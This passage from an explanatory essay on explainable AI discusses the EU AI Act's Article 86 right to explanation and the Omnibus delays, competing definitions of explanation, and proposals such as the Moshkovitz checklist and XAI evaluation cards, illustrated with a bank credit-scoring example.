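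Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. They can ask an organisation that relied on a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, notes that the right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. That list includes credit checks on individuals. The system need not make the decision alone, so our applicant could use this right even if a loan officer had read the score and made the final decision.

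It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). It postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm COBALT. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations, so it seems to be in force. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so a bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

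The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them. This duty also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. Until it ends, applicants may not know that there was a high-risk system to ask about.

### Keeping several meanings

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl argue in *Social Construction of XAI* (2022) that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. They draw on a theory of how technologies develop, in which different groups see the same invention differently and its meaning stays flexible until one view prevails, an outcome called closure.

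The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who developed the theory, used the bicycle as an example. In the late nineteenth century, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many others thought it was dangerous. If everyone had accepted the young men's view of what a bicycle was for, manufacturers would have had little reason to develop the lower, safer bicycle that replaced the high-wheeler.

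Ehsan and Riedl worry that settling on a definition too early would hold back explainable AI in the same way. The history of counterfactuals supports their concern. Before 2017, "explanation" usually meant an account of a model's internal logic. A standard based on that meaning would have excluded counterfactuals, but the European court now suggests something very similar to them.

People can keep several meanings without losing track of them. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations along three dimensions:

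- Source: does the information come from the process that made the decision, or from a separate system that observed it?
- Depth: does the explanation cover only how the model used this applicant's figures, or also how the model came out of its training data?
- Scope: is the explanation about particular decisions, or does it teach people how the system behaves in general?

The bank's formula and the analyst's approximation of the network differ in source. The mistake with the returned letters is a matter of depth, because finding it requires asking where the weights came from. These labels are more informative than "explainable" but easy to confuse. Sheh and Monteath themselves swap the labels for depth and scope in a later passage.

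Even so, their scheme leaves open what an explanation must achieve. They think that for a service robot, an explanation people will accept may be better than a true one, provided it plausibly fits what the robot does, but for legal compliance they want the true reason. A bank that could choose between these standards would have an incentive to give rejected applicants a reason they will accept instead of the true one.

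Researchers can therefore explore several meanings at once, but our applicant and the bank need to know what explanation the bank must give. Courts can settle that without causing the early closure that Ehsan and Riedl fear, because a ruling on credit scores doesn't restrict what a researcher studying circuits may call an explanation.

### Naming the goal instead

Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People usually want it as a means to another goal, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision. If they focus on interpretability itself, they may overlook other ways to reach that goal. Krishnan recommends discussing the goal itself wherever possible.

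This works well for some of the campaigner's concerns. The bank can find out whether the formula underestimates renters, without explaining any individual decision, by checking whether renters who got loans repay more often than homeowners with the same scores. If they do, the bank has a problem to fix even if it can explain the formula well.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticise the reasoning that links explanations to goals, using trust as their main example. Many papers assume that someone who can explain a model can justify its decisions to the people affected, who will then trust it. But an explanation is not enough to produce trust, because people may understand a justification and still reject it, like the German consumer who asked what a home has to do with finances. Nor is an explanation necessary, since people also trust systems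 that nobody has explained to them when those systems have a good record or come from someone with a good reputation.

Renftle and colleagues then ask what explanation methods can do. In their example, Alice's spam filter has just caught an email. She could reasonably ask why it caught that email, how the filter works, whether it works like her old filter, or why its classification differs from hers. They list seven such questions and conclude that current methods can answer only those that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret.

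Answering it involves approximating the model with something simpler, as the analyst did for the bank's network, and translating the model's inputs into terms people know. The translation is easy for the loan, because people already know what income and debt are, but much harder for a photograph that reaches the model as thousands of pixel values.

The conclusion seems a little too strong. The bank doesn't need a simple function to find out whether a debt of 24 per cent would have been enough, because it can run the network again. But Renftle and colleagues are right that researchers should show a method reaches its goal before they promise trust.

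But dropping the word would not remove the need for explanations. By the European court's reasoning, applicants have to understand why a bank refused them in order to contest the decision. A bank that promised "contestability" would still have to decide which reasons to give and what to compare the applicant with. The names of goals can also be as vague as "explainability". In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 researchers and practitioners said they wanted their explanations to increase trust, which could mean anything from more accurate reliance on a model to fewer complaints.

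### Declaring the sense and the test

Moshkovitz and colleagues would accept the word as long as researchers said precisely what they meant by it. Their survey suggests that people often choose methods on a different basis. When asked why they had picked a method, 18 of the 34 respondents mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 16 mentioned popularity, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. The respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques in total.

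One proposal is a checklist of five things that a paper on explainability should provide. A bank, for example, could fill it in for a letter that tells applicants their debt limit.

| What the checklist asks for | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| A precise definition of the aim | To tell a refused applicant the smallest cut in debt that would have led to approval |
| A claim that could turn out false | "With debt of 24 per cent you would have been approved" |
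| A test of faithfulness that fits the aim | Run the model with debt of 24 per cent and everything else unchanged |
| A real use | Helping applicants decide how much debt to pay off |
| A test in that setting, with people | Send half of the refused applicants the limit and compare how many later get a loan |

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactuals as a good example because a counterfactual has a clear objective, which makes the answers easy to write. Their bad example is research that claims to find "human-understandable concepts" in a network without defining what a concept is. A method's settings also need explaining. For instance, LIME's users have to choose the size of the neighbourhood, but it is not clear what feature of the explanation they are choosing.

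Some people would rather build methods first and define terms later, since deep learning produced useful networks long before any theory of why they work. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became more accurate on shared tests, while explainability researchers have no comparable way to measure theirs. The reply is convincing because the faithfulness tests discussed earlier disagree with each other, so a method can easily improve on one and get worse on another.

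The checklist is not entirely neutral. It requires tests with people, or at least tests that experiments with people have validated, because the team believes explanations are valuable only if someone can understand and act on them. A philosopher who followed Hempel could state a clear sense of "explanation" and still fail the last item. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly allow for this by criticizing methods that promise to help people, not research that studies a model's internals for scientific reasons. They also note that even faithfulness may be unnecessary if a person only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

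Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) found several problems in eleven surveys of the field, including that papers use one name for different metrics and different names for the same property. Their paper, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, proposes that anyone who introduces a metric for evaluating explanations should fill in a card with twelve fields. These include the property the metric is supposed to measure, whether the evaluation involved people, what the metric assumes, when it fails, and how a method could score well without being any better.

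Such a card would have helped with the deletion test on the loan. The bank would have to state under "assumptions" that it took the replacement figures from the average applicant, and under "known failures" that the result reverses with the barely approved applicant's figures. It would also have to admit that it could favour its preferred explanation by its choice of reference applicant.

Gipiškis and Kurasova include a completed card for a similar image test, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels and measures the area under the model's confidence curve. The area is small if the confidence drops quickly, so a low value is good. But they write that a method could get a "high" score by making the confidence drop with unnatural-looking images. They seem to use "high" to mean good, and none of the card's twelve fields is for stating which direction is better. A reader who compared the card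 with published numbers could easily get the ranking of methods backwards.

Getting people to use the cards will be harder than adding a missing field. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops, adding the cards to existing conference checklists, and having language models draft the factual parts. They also concede that the cards won't settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. A researcher could also fill in every field honestly but use a test that doesn't matter to anyone.

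Declaring a test lets other people object to it, though it doesn't make the test a good one. The bank could apply the idea to its letters by adding a line such as "We compared you with our average applicant." The applicant could then ask to be compared with the colleague who got the loan.
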